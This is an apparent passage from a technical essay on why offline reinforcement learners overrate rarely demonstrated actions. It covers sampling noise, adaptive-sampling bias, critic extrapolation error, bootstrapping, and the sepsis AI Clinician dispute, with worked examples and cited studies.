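If the demonstrator takes an action with probability $e$ in a situation that occurs $T$ times, the records contain about $eT$ trials of it, and the standard error is about $s/\sqrt{eT}$. If the situation occurs a thousand times, an action that the demonstrator takes 1% of the time gets about ten trials.

Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, describe the same problem for whole policies. In their example, a learner must choose between two policies. The records cover the better policy well, so its estimate is close to its true value. The worse policy often calls for actions that the records seldom contain, so its estimate could be far from its true value, and even higher than the better policy's estimate. The standard estimator in this field divides each recorded reward by the probability of the recorded action. A reward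 from an action with a probability of 1% is therefore multiplied by 100, and a single lucky outcome can raise the estimate of a whole policy.

They split the learner's loss into parts, much as the previous section split the overestimate, and regard the overestimate of the chosen policy as the hardest part to control. Earlier guarantees for such learners therefore assumed that the records covered every action well. They call this assumption uniform overlap and point out that it often fails, for instance when some actions are expensive.

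### Several alternatives at once

A situation usually offers more than one alternative, and a single lucky average is enough to cause an override. With ten alternatives, each worth −0.5 and each tried once, the learner stays with the demonstrated action only if all ten averages fall below zero. If the errors are independent, this happens with probability $0.69^{10}$, or 2.5%, so the learner wrongly overrides the demonstrated action 97.5% of the time. With ten trials of each alternative, it does so about 44% of the time, and with a hundred, about three times in a million.

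When the alternatives in one situation have been tried different numbers of times, wrongful overrides concentrate on the less tried ones. Suppose there are two alternatives, both worth −0.5, one tried once and the other ten times. The learner wrongly overrides in 35% of datasets, and in 88% of those cases it takes the action tried once. The two actions are equally bad, so the difference comes entirely from the number of trials.

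Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) give an extreme example with 1,000 actions in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*. One action succeeds 99% of the time and was tried 10,000 times. The other 999 succeed 1% of the time and were tried once each. About ten of these single trials will have succeeded by luck, giving those actions an average of 100%. The good action almost certainly failed at least once in 10,000 trials, so its average is slightly lower, and more trials of it would not help. A learner that picks the highest average will choose an action that nearly always fails, except in the roughly four datasets out of 100,000 where none of the 999 single trials succeeded.

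They admit that the example may look contrived, but argue that it resembles ordinary tasks if we count policies instead of single actions. A task with 20 situations and two actions in each has about a million deterministic policies, and demonstrations typically come from only a few similar policies.

A bound that they prove explains why good demonstrations are not enough. In the notation of the previous section, with $j$ the best action and $i^*$ the one with the highest estimate,

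$$Q_j-Q_{i^*}\;\le\;\min_i\big[(Q_j-Q_i)+(Q_i-\hat Q_i)\big]+\max_i\big(\hat Q_i-Q_i\big).$$

The minimum is small if at least one good action has an estimate that is not far too low, and many trials of a competent demonstrator's action will ensure this. But the maximum is small only if the learner does not greatly overestimate any action, including those the demonstrator rarely took. A single large overestimate can therefore do great harm, even though underestimating a bad action does none.

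The bound describes the worst case, and real tasks need not come close to it. Buckman and colleagues argue that many will come close, because most possible policies are bad and most are poorly represented in the data. If so, a policy that the learner overrates by accident is probably bad. The argument is plausible for tasks such as stacking blocks, where most sequences of movements accomplish nothing. However, it treats errors as roughly independent, and the errors of neighbouring actions are not.

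### When the demonstrator is easy to beat

All the alternatives above were worse than the demonstrated action, so every override was wrongful. If the alternative is instead better by 0.5, the learner takes it 69% of the time after one trial and 94% of the time after ten. With fewer trials, the learner misses the improvement more often, but every override it makes is correct.

A learner faces a mixture of both cases. Let a share $p$ of alternatives be better than the demonstrated action by 0.5 and the rest worse by 0.5, with one alternative in each situation. If $q$ is the probability of overriding in favour of a worse alternative, the share of overrides that are wrongful is

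$$\frac{(1-p)\,q}{(1-p)\,q+p\,(1-q)}.$$

| Alternatives that are truly better | Wrongful share of overrides, one trial each | Wrongful share of overrides, ten trials each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 35% |
| 50% | 31% | 5.7% |
| 90% | 4.7% | 0.7% |

The learner benefits on average from overriding when $p$ is greater than $q$. After one trial, this requires at least 31% of alternatives to be better than the demonstrated action, but after ten trials 5.7% is enough.

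A larger share of a learner's overrides are wrongful when the demonstrator is skilled, because few alternatives are better than what an expert does and an expert seldom tries them. If 10% of the alternatives are better and the expert tries each one once, four overrides in five are wrongful. If half of the alternatives are better and a clumsy demonstrator tries each one ten times, about one override in seventeen is wrongful. A learner could therefore do well with a beginner's recordings and badly with an expert's, even with the same override rule.

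### When trial counts do not predict mistakes

Wrongful overrides cannot concentrate on rarely tried actions if the records contain the same number of trials of every action, as could happen if a program chose actions at random to collect the data. The learner will still wrongly override the demonstrated action at times, but mostly with alternatives that are nearly as good.

Trial counts are also a poor guide if some actions have much noisier outcomes than others. The formula depends on $s/\sqrt n$, so ten trials of an action whose outcomes have a standard deviation of 3.2 give about as precise an estimate as one trial of an action with a standard deviation of 1. If an action always has the same outcome in a given situation, one trial is enough to learn its value, and the learner has no reason to distrust that estimate. Some simulated tasks are close to this, but using a real gripper on a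 real block usually isn't.

The derivation also needs at least one trial, so it does not cover actions that the demonstrator never took.

### Records that someone gathered adaptively

So far, we have assumed that the number of times an action is tried doesn't depend on the results, but when people choose what to try, it usually does. Someone who tries a new grasp and drops the block may well go back to the old one, so the record for the new grasp ends with a failure.

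Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the result the hot stove effect. Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, traces the name to Mark Twain's observation that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on one again, even when the stove is cold. Denrell and March show that repeating what has succeeded creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and novel ones. This happens because a learner that acts while it learns stops trying the options it underrates, so it gets no further results that could correct the error.

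The bias arises even when a person keeps sampling an option but takes fewer further samples after a poor start. Denrell (2024) analyses this case in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, with an example in which outcomes are normal with mean zero and standard deviation one. The person takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first two average +1, the ten new samples dilute them and the expected final average is 1/6. If they average −1, the single new sample leaves the expected final average at −2/3. Across all cases, the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of final averages are negative. The bias would be positive if the person took more samples after a poor start than after a good one.

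Using Bayes' rule removes part of the problem. Denrell shows that if people start from a correct prior expectation and update it properly, their beliefs are right on average, regardless of how they decide when to sample. But most people still end up with a belief below that average. With the same sampling rule, 53% of the final beliefs in his simulations were below the prior mean when single outcomes had the same variance as the true values, and 58% were when outcomes had five times that variance.

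Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove the result for data collection in general, where a procedure repeatedly picks one of several options and records the outcome. Each option's average is, in expectation, either correct or too low if the procedure meets two conditions. The first, called Exploit, is that if the procedure would pick an option with a given average, it would also pick that option with a higher average, all else being equal. The second, independence of irrelevant options, is that when the procedure passes over an option, that option's past outcomes do not affect which of the others it picks. With only two options, Exploit alone is enough. The bias is zero only if the number of times an option is tried does not depend on its outcomes.

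In their smallest example, a procedure tries each of two options once and gives a third trial to the one that did better, with ties going to the first. If the first option is the side grasp, with a success rate of 80%, and the second is the grasp from above, with 60%, their formulas give averages that are too low by 4.8 and 2.4 percentage points. The better option has the larger bias here, so the bias is not always largest for the option that looks worse. In longer simulations with five options, procedures that always picked the highest average left some options with a lasting negative bias, because those options were never tried again. Procedures that picked at random a tenth of the time had almost no bias in the long run.

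In the worked example, this kind of record-keeping can shift wrongful overrides from rarely tried alternatives to those tried more often. Suppose the demonstrator tries the alternative worth −0.5 once, gives it up if the outcome is negative, and otherwise tries it nine more times. An alternative with one trial on record then always has a negative average, so the learner never overrides in its favour. Wrongful overrides occur in only 3.2% of datasets, and all of them favour an alternative with ten trials. But if the alternative is instead worth +0.5, the learner takes it only 67% of the time, compared with 94% if the demonstrator had always completed ten trials.

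Denrell and March find a similar trade-off in the remedies. Slower or less precise adaptation, and less reliable memory of past results, make people more willing to take up risky and new activities, but also more likely to persist with options that really are poor.

Researchers have found patterns in human behaviour that fit the hot stove effect. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, describes a study by Dittmar and Duchin in which company executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later held less debt and invested less. The effect predicts this, but executives who had correctly learned from a bankruptcy how dangerous debt can be would behave the same way. The study is therefore stronger evidence that bad experiences reduce risk-taking than that the resulting beliefs are too pessimistic.

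### When adaptive records err upward

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, object that the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleads practitioners. The theorem covers an option fixed in advance at a time fixed in advance. If outcomes also determine when the trials stop, or which option someone then looks at, the bias can be positive. For a fixed option, with $\hat\mu$ the average, $\mu$ the true value and $N$ the number of trials, they show that

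$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu-\mu]=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\mu,N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}.$$

The average is too low in expectation if high averages tend to come with many trials, which is the hot stove effect, and too high if they tend to come with few. One of their examples of the second case is a person who stops at the first success. Suppose a demonstrator practises the grasp from above until it works once. If the true success rate is 60%, their formula gives an expected recorded rate of 77%, because an early success ends the trials before any failures can lower the average.

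Selecting which recordings to keep can have a similar effect. If a team keeps only successful recordings, much as Nair and colleagues did for stacking, every remaining action has a recorded success rate of 100%, including one that usually fails but happened to work once.

An override is a choice based on outcomes, which biases the chosen action's estimate upward even when adaptive sampling has biased all the estimates downward. Nie and colleagues point out that both can be true. The option with the highest average in any one dataset is probably overrated, but different options come out highest in different datasets, and each can still be underrated on average across datasets. The sign of the combined effect depends on the procedure. For one well-known algorithm that searches for the best option, Shin and colleagues prove that the average of the option it reports is always too high in expectation,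 despite the downward bias from its sampling.

Whether the estimates for rare actions tend to be too high or too low depends on why the actions are rare. If a demonstrator gave up an action after a recorded failure, its estimate is probably too low. If the failure happened before recording began, the dataset contains no trace of it, so the learner has no reason to avoid the action.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

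The argument supports the claim that most wrongful overrides favour novel actions, provided that trial counts are unequal, noise levels are similar and the counts do not depend on outcomes. It does not imply that most overrides favour novel actions, or that most novel actions are bad.

In a hypothetical example, a learner faces 2,000 situations, each with one alternative to the demonstrated action. In 1,000 of them the alternative is novel, with one recorded trial, and in the other 1,000 it has ten. In each group, 500 alternatives are better than the demonstrated action by 0.5 and 500 are worse by 0.5. The expected counts are as follows.

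| | Novel (one trial) | Familiar (ten trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overrides | 346 | 472 |
| Wrongful overrides | 154 | 28 |
| All overrides | 500 | 500 |

About 84% of the wrongful overrides favour novel actions, although only half of all overrides do and only half of the novel actions are bad. Still, 69% of the overrides that favour novel actions are improvements.

Whether most overrides favour novel actions depends largely on how many such actions there are. A robot arm can move in so many ways that nearly every precise movement is new to the records, so nearly every override will be novel, good or bad. Counting how often a learner departs from the data doesn't show how many of those departures are wrongful. To find that out, an engineer needs the true values of both the learner's action and the one it replaced, for instance from trying each of them many times.

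Whether most novel actions are bad depends on the task and on why the demonstrator did not take them. An expert may not take an action because it fails, because it is expensive, or because nobody has thought of it. Even where most novel actions are bad, the wrongful overrides may fall on other actions. In the example of the demonstrator who gives up after one bad outcome, every alternative was worse than the demonstrated action, yet the learner never overrode in favour of an alternative that had been tried only once.

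## How learned critics misjudge actions outside the demonstrations

The mistakes in the previous section came from luck, and enough trials of every action would remove nearly all of them. But a critic can badly misjudge an action even if the records contain no noise, because training fits a single function to all the records.

### Accurate on average, wrong where data are sparse

Training reduces the critic's average squared error over the records, so each action counts in proportion to how often the demonstrator took it. If an action makes up a share $e$ of the records and the average squared error over all of them is $M$, the average squared error on that action can be as high as $M/e$. The typical error on an action in 1% of the records can therefore be ten times the typical error overall. If an action never appears in the records, its error doesn't affect $M$ and can be any size.

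Fujimoto and colleagues coined the term "extrapolation error" for errors that arise because the learner's policy takes different actions from those in the records. These errors can go in either direction, but a learner that picks the highest estimate ends up with a lasting overestimate.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, express the overestimate as an average of errors. They study single decisions, such as which treatment to give a patient, so bootstrapping plays no part. In the notation used so far, if a learner's policy $\pi$ takes action $\pi(s)$ in situation $s$, the critic overstates the policy's value by

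$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\hat Q(s,\pi(s))-Q(s,\pi(s))\big].$$

This average runs over the actions the learner would choose, whereas a test of the critic's accuracy averages over the actions the demonstrator chose, so the two can differ greatly. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025) likewise observe in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the bias of estimates computed from a fitted model is largest when the new policy takes some actions much more often than the old one did.

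### A straight line fitted to a peak

In the simpler of two constructions by Bastani and colleagues, the only decision is the size of a treatment $t$ between 0 and 1. For a robot, $t$ could be gripping force as a fraction of the maximum. The outcome rises linearly from zero at $t=0$ to a peak of $y_{\max}$ at $t=t_0$, then falls linearly to zero at $t=1$. The records are unlimited in number, free of noise and spread evenly over all values of $t$.

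The model is a line through the origin, $\hat f(t)=\beta t$. Least squares gives it the slope

$$\beta=\frac{\mathbb{E}[t f(t)]}{\mathbb{E}[t^2]}=\frac{(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}/6}{1/3}=\frac{(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}}{2}.$$

The slope is positive, so the estimate is highest at $t=1$, where the true outcome is zero. The overestimate there is the entire prediction, $(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}/2$. The average squared error over the records is $\varepsilon(4-\varepsilon)\,y_{\max}^2/12$, where $\varepsilon=1-t_0$. As the peak moves closer to 1, the average squared error shrinks toward zero while the overestimate grows toward $y_{\max}$.

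Suppose a robot lifts a block more reliably the harder it grips, up to a success rate of 100% at 0.99 of full force. Beyond that the block starts to crack, and at full force every lift fails. A straight line fitted to success rate against grip force accounts for 96% of the variation in success, with a root-mean-square error of about 6 percentage points, but it predicts 99.5% success at full force. A demonstrator who grips at 0.9 of full force succeeds 91% of the time. The line predicts that gripping at full force instead would raise the success rate by 10 points. If the learner overrides the demonstrator on that basis, the success rate falls to zero.

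The number alone would not look suspicious, since 99.5% is close to the best rate that any force achieves. Forces above the peak account for 1% of the records, so the problem isn't a lack of trials, as it was in the earlier example of the box-moving robot, where the demonstrator had used only three low speeds. About 98% of the line's squared error comes from the records above the peak. A single slope can't follow both the rise and the fall, and least squares produces one that fits the other 99% of the data.

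Bastani and colleagues concede that outcomes rarely drop so sharply after such a small change in treatment. They needed the drop only because their example has one variable. They argue that a model with many variables has many more regions with little data where it can be wrong, and they expect the overestimate to grow with the number of variables. This is plausible, but their example does not prove it.

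A more flexible curve could follow the peak, but it can also make larger errors between the samples it is fitted to. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) considered ten actions that all had the same true value in any given situation, with that value varying smoothly across situations. For each action, they fitted a polynomial to exact true values at a set of sampled situations, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring situations each time. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. When they used a polynomial flexible enough to match every sample, both the errors between samples and the overestimate grew.

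They also prove a lower bound on the overestimate that doesn't depend on chance. If $m$ actions are equally good and their estimation errors sum to zero, with an average square of $C$, the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For ten actions with a typical error of 6 points ($C = 36$), the overestimate is at least 2 points.

### A penalty that invents a benefit

Engineers usually restrain flexible models by regularization, which adds a penalty for large coefficients to the quantity that training minimises. In ridge regression, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. The other construction by Bastani and colleagues shows that regularization can cause an overestimate even when the model can represent the truth.

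An agency places refugees in location A ($t=0$) or location B ($t=1$), a setting that Bastani and colleagues also simulate in detail. Each person has one attribute $x$, which is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one. The expected outcome is $bx$, with $b>0$, wherever the person goes, so no placement policy can improve on any other. The model is

$$\hat f(x,t)=\beta_1 t+\beta_2 x+\beta_3\,tx .$$

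The term $tx$ lets the effect of the location depend on the person. Without it, the model would recommend the same location for everyone. The true coefficients are $0$, $b$ and $0$.

Now suppose the agency has sent nearly everyone to B. In almost every record $t=1$, so $tx$ and $x$ are the same number. The records determine the sum $\beta_2+\beta_3=b$ very precisely but contain little information about how to divide it, so the division depends mostly on the penalty. Putting all of $b$ on one coefficient gives a sum of squares of $b^2$, while an even split gives $b^2/2$, so ridge regression sets both coefficients to about $b/2$.

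For location B the fitted model predicts $bx$, which is correct. For location A it predicts $bx/2$, which is half the true value. When $x$ is negative, $bx/2$ is higher than $bx$, so the learner sends everyone with a negative $x$ to A and expects each of them to gain $b|x|/2$. Averaged over the whole population, the invented gain is

$$\frac{b}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[|x|\,\mathbb{1}(x<0)\big]=\frac{b}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.20\,b .$$

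The true gain is zero. If 1% of past placements were in A, the model's typical error over the records is only $0.05\,b$.

The even split is the limiting case in which A has hardly any records. Let $k$ be the number of records from A and $\Lambda$ the weight of the penalty when added to the total squared error. If $\Lambda$ is small compared with the size of the whole dataset, minimising the penalised error gives approximately

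$$\beta_3=\frac{\Lambda}{2\Lambda+k}\,b .$$

With $\Lambda=10$, the false coefficient is close to $b/2$ when A has no records, $b/3$ when it has ten, and about $b/100$ when it has a thousand. The error therefore shrinks as trials of the rare action accumulate, much as sampling noise does. More records from B do not change it.

Bastani and colleagues prove a stricter result, in which the error over the records goes to zero as the dataset grows but the invented gain stays above about $0.13\,b$. They let placements in A become rarer as the dataset grows and choose a penalty strong enough to outweigh them. They acknowledge that in a fixed problem with a correct model family, the overestimate would eventually disappear. Their result shows that a large dataset and a small average error do not guarantee a sound estimate for a rare action.

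### Why the usual checks miss these errors

Researchers often judge a new policy by the predictions of a fitted model. Bastani and colleagues examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model and then used it to improve decisions. In 53 of them, the reported improvement also came from a model's predictions, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the decisions. The most common defence was the model's accuracy, cited by 25 papers, while seven cited its calibration. If a model is calibrated, grasps that it gives a 70% chance of success, for example, succeed about 70% of the time.

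Accuracy and calibration both measure the model's performance on recorded actions. In the two constructions, nearly all the records lie where the model is right or nearly right, so it does well on both measures. The errors that matter are in the region with the few remaining records, and the learner chooses its actions from that region.

Random assignment, which both constructions assume, prevents a different error. If a demonstrator uses the grasp from above only on blocks that feel light, and nobody records the weight, the grasp will look better than it is. Choosing actions at random prevents this, but a straight line still can't fit a peak. And if only 1% of people are randomly assigned to A, there will be too few records of A to outweigh the penalty.

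Sample splitting removes overestimation due to chance. An engineer divides the records in two, uses one half to choose actions, and fits a separate model to the other half to evaluate them. An estimate that was too high by chance in one half will probably not be too high in the other. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt built a learning algorithm on this idea, using one set of estimates to select the action and another to estimate its value. He proved that this value is, in expectation, no higher than that of the best action, provided that both sets of estimates are unbiased. In the two constructions, the estimates are biased. With unlimited data, both halves give the same slope for the line, and in the ridge example, both divide $b$ in nearly the same way. The evaluating model therefore also predicts a gain that does not exist.

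One evaluation method removes the bias by using the recorded outcomes to correct the model's estimate. Wherever a recorded action matches the one the new policy would take, the engineer subtracts the model's prediction from the outcome and divides the difference by the probability of the recorded action, then adds the average to the model's estimate. Bastani and colleagues note that this is unbiased for any model, however poor, if the probabilities are known and the records are separate from those that trained the policy. However, the method becomes very noisy when the probabilities are small, and it cannot be used for an action that the demonstrator never takes.

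### Rare actions look best where the demonstrator does worst

In the ridge example, the penalty pulls the estimate for the rare location halfway toward zero for every person. This makes the location look better or worse depending on how well the person would have done in the usual location. People with a positive $x$ seem to lose by going to A, and people with a negative $x$ seem to gain.

The same pattern appears whenever a critic pulls its estimates for rare actions toward one neutral value $m$. Suppose it estimates the demonstrated action's value $Q_D$ correctly, and the alternative is truly worse by $d$. If the critic keeps only a fraction $w$ of the alternative's distance from $m$, its estimate is $m+w(Q_D-d-m)$. This exceeds $Q_D$, and causes a wrongful override, when

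$$m-Q_D>\frac{w}{1-w}\,d .$$

In this example, the neutral success rate is 50% and $w=\tfrac12$. On a slippery block, the side grasp succeeds 20% of the time and the grasp from above 10%. The critic estimates 30% for the grasp from above, so the learner overrides the side grasp and halves its success rate. On an easy block, the side grasp succeeds 80% of the time and the grasp from above 90%. The critic estimates 70% for the grasp from above, so the learner keeps the side grasp and misses an improvement.

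This kind of error leads the learner to wrongly override the demonstrator with rare actions in situations where the demonstrator does badly. An engineer reviewing these overrides might find them convincing, since a demonstrator who succeeds one time in five seems easy to improve on.

The choice of neutral value therefore matters. If the agency penalised only the coefficient of $tx$, ridge regression would put all of $b$ on $x$, and the invented benefit would disappear. This penalty assumes that location affects everyone equally, which happens to be true in this example. The ordinary penalty treats a person's attribute and its interaction with the location as equally plausible explanations of the outcome.

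Neural networks have no coefficient with such a clear meaning, but their predictions often show a similar pull. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. The predictions moved toward a constant, usually close to the best single prediction possible without seeing the input. For a network trained on squared error, that best prediction is the average of the target values in its training data. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the networks' later layers, so the constant terms in those layers largely determined the output.

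A critic that behaved this way would give an unfamiliar action roughly the average value of all its training data, and the learner would tend to override wherever the demonstrated action's value was below that average. But critics may not follow this pattern reliably. Kang and colleagues tested networks that learned from fixed answers, whereas a bootstrapped critic learns partly from its own estimates. Their hypothesis also concerns inputs with very many numbers, and a robot's action may have only a few.

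Kang and colleagues also report that adversarial inputs, which are deliberately adjusted to mislead a network, do not always follow the pattern. Training a policy against a critic involves a similar adjustment. *MAD-TD* (2024) points out that every policy update looks for an action that maximises the critic's value. The critic may give most unfamiliar actions an average score, but the policy searches for those with high scores.

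### How an inflated value spreads to earlier situations

A bootstrapped critic also passes errors from one situation to another. The training target in Q-learning, the standard method of this kind, is

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a'),$$

where the maximum covers every action available in the next situation $s'$, including those that the demonstrator never took there. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the overestimate that this maximum causes. If $n$ next actions are equally good and their errors are independent and spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$, the target is too high by $\gamma\epsilon\,(n-1)/(n+1)$ on average. With five actions, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, that is 0.06.

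For an untried action, a single large error can matter more than this average. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for lifting a block and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma=0.9$. It can lift the block at once, which succeeds 80% of the time, or push it to the edge of the table and lift it from there. At the edge, the demonstrator always used a side grasp, which succeeds 50% of the time, but the robot could also scoop the block up from below. Nobody has tried scooping, and the critic estimates that it would succeed 95% of the time, when the true rate is only 10%.

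| Action | Recorded trials | True value, if the robot acts well afterwards | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift at once | 800 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Push to the edge | 200 | 0.45 | 0.855 |
| At the edge: side grasp | 200 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| At the edge: scoop | 0 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The true value of pushing is $0.9\times0.50=0.45$, because the best next action is the side grasp. The critic's training target is $0.9\times\max(0.50,\,0.95)=0.855$, because the maximum selects the scoop. Pushing now appears better than lifting immediately, so the learner overrides the demonstrator in the first situation and again at the edge. It gets a value of $0.9\times0.10=0.09$ instead of 0.80.

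The override in the first situation favours the push, a familiar action with 200 recorded trials, but the mistake originates in a novel action. Counting trials would therefore not have revealed the problem. More recordings of the push would not have revealed it either, since they would only confirm that the push earns no immediate reward and brings the block to the edge.

An inflated value spreads only if it is high enough to be the maximum at each step. If the critic had estimated 85% for the scoop, the target for pushing would have been 0.765, and the learner would have lifted the block at once. If it had estimated 5%, the scoop would not have been the maximum, and the error would not have affected any other estimate. With the original estimate of 95%, the error would also reach any situation one step before the first, where the target would be $0.9\times0.855\approx0.77$ instead of the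 correct 0.72.

Wang and Wang's critic, which learns from the total reward that followed each recorded sequence, would correctly value the push at 0.45. It could still overrate the scoop, but that error would do harm only at the edge of the table. In Hu and colleagues' method, the inflated value enters the target only if the learner's own policy proposes the scoop, but training pushes the policy toward actions the critic scores highly. *SMAC* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which targets that are too high lead the policy to choose bad unseen actions more often.

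Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that overestimates in practice differ between situations and actions, so bootstrapping spreads false information about which situations are worth reaching.

A critic's errors can accumulate even when the records cover every action. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this with a simulated combination lock, a long row of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the learner one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They compared a critic that bootstraps after every step with one that adds up the rewards of 64 steps before it bootstraps. They trained both on evenly covered data, the kind that suited them best. As they lengthened the lock from 256 states to 4,096, the critic that bootstrapped at every step deteriorated faster, and its value estimates had larger errors.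 No action in this task was novel, so in a long task a learner can wrongly override the demonstrator even if the demonstrator has tried every action.

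## Evidence from records of human decisions

Records of human decisions show the outcome of the action the person took, but not what the alternatives would have led to. Much of the evidence on wrongful overrides is therefore indirect, such as doctors finding a learner's choices implausible or its estimates turning out too good to be true. The best-studied case is sepsis treatment.

### Minimal treatment for the sickest patients

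In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Intensive-care doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and they disagree about how much of each to give. Since researchers can't let a program experiment freely on patients, they train learners on hospital records, with the doctors as demonstrators.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used the records of 19,275 patients. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and sorted the doses of two treatments into five levels each, giving 25 combinations. The only reward came at the end of the stay, +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not.

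The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure. Doctors usually treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the records contain many poor outcomes for aggressive treatment and few or no poor outcomes for minimal treatment. As in the ridge example of the previous section, rare actions look best in the situations where the demonstrator performs worst. Gottesman and colleagues comment that the recommendation makes little clinical sense.

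The model's estimate of the learned policy's value, about 70, was also implausible. With a discount factor of 0.95, an average stay of 13 steps and a mortality of 21%, the doctors' policy is worth about $0.95^{13}\times(79-21)\approx 30$. If every patient survived, the value would rise to about 50, only half of the apparent gain. To reach 70 by the same formula, the average stay would also have to shrink to about seven steps (Gottesman and colleagues say fewer than six).

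Estimates based on recorded outcomes could not show how good the learned policy was. The basic method counts only patients whose doctors followed the policy at every step. If doctors chose the policy's treatment half the time, they would match it throughout a 13-step stay for one patient in 8,192, or about two of the 19,275 patients. The spread of the estimates was many orders of magnitude wider than the range of possible values. A steadier method, which used a model to reduce the noise, put the learned policy above the doctors'. But the model's overestimates carry over into that method's results, and the advantage disappeared when Gottesman and colleagues used a similar method without the model.

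They also tested how much the recommendations depended on the random starting point of the clustering. They grouped patients into 100 clusters, trained a policy, and then repeated both steps from four other random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments, and with 200 clusters the agreement fell to 14%. Either many of the treatments are about equally good, or much of the difference the learner found between them was error.

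### Few records, from the wrong patients

Scarce data cannot fully explain the recommendation of minimal treatment, because the patients who received it also differed from the rest. Suppose 950 of 1,000 patients are critically ill and 50 are only moderately ill. The doctors can see the difference, but the learner's data doesn't record it. The doctors treat every critically ill patient aggressively, and 40% die. They give the moderately ill minimal treatment, and 10% die. If the critically ill had received minimal treatment, 60% of them would have died.

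The records therefore show a mortality of 40% for aggressive treatment and 10% for minimal treatment. A learner that compares these figures will recommend minimal treatment for everyone. It will predict that minimal treatment lowers mortality among the critically ill by 30 percentage points, when it actually raises it by 20. Statisticians call this confounding by severity. Ten times as many records would give the same two percentages.

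Scarcity makes the comparison worse, because with only five moderately ill patients instead of 50, the recorded mortality for minimal treatment would be zero in 59% of datasets. Scarcity and confounding also have the same cause. Doctors almost never withhold treatment from the critically ill, so there are few records of minimal treatment, and those few come from healthier patients. Adding severity to the learner's description of each patient would remove the confounding, but the learner would then have to extrapolate to critically ill patients, since none of them had received minimal treatment.

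In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found the same bias against aggressive treatment in records of 21,189 intensive-care stays. In many of the learner's situations, doctors gave much higher vasopressor doses to patients in septic shock, a severe form of sepsis, than to other patients in the same situation. The doctors must have used information that the learner's description lacked. Liu and colleagues regrouped the patients so that those in the same situation were more alike in illness, treatment and outcome.

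Some confounding probably remained. Even after the regrouping, the estimated value of always giving the least fluid and no vasopressors did not differ significantly from that of the doctors' actual treatment. The learner also rejected 69.9% of the doctors' decisions as inferior with 99% confidence. That confidence level came from repeatedly resampling the records, which measures how much an estimate varies by chance but does not correct for confounding, because the same confounding is present in every resample.

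### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the best-known learner of this kind, the AI Clinician, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). It sorts patients into 750 states and recommends one of 25 treatments for each state. They reported that its choices had, on average, a reliably higher value than the doctors'. In a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses matched its recommendations.

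Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) objected in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. *How Consistent Are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) summarises one of their arguments, which is essentially the optimizer's curse. In severely ill patients, the usual treatments have consistently poor results, while rarer treatments may have high but noisy estimates, so the learner may recommend something dangerous. Jeter and colleagues also trained their own model on data from 5,366 patients. In most of their runs, the standard evaluation method rated a policy of giving no drugs above the doctors' treatment.

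The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) that they had removed rare actions so the system could choose only among treatments that doctors gave relatively often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had given the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time.

That figure offers limited reassurance. In the other 237 states, almost a third of the total, doctors had given the recommended treatment in 5% of cases or fewer. The 5% threshold is also low, since doctors who chose evenly among 25 treatments would give each one 4% of the time. In a state where doctors gave the recommended treatment 6% of the time, following the system would still override 94% of their decisions.

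A percentage also doesn't show the number of trials. A dataset the size of Gottesman and colleagues' has about 250,000 treatment decisions, or about 330 per state, so 5% of the decisions in a state is about 17 trials. With 17 trials and a survival rate near 80%, the standard error is roughly 10 percentage points. If ten equally good treatments had 17 trials each, the highest estimate would be about 15 points too high. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues later reconstructed the system in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) and estimated values for any treatment with more than five records in a state. With six records, the standard error is about 16 points.

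The reply answers part of the objection. Removing rare actions prevents the learner from recommending a treatment that no doctor has tried in that state. It does less to reduce sampling noise, and it does not address confounding, because if doctors gave a treatment to 6% of patients, those patients may have been unusual.

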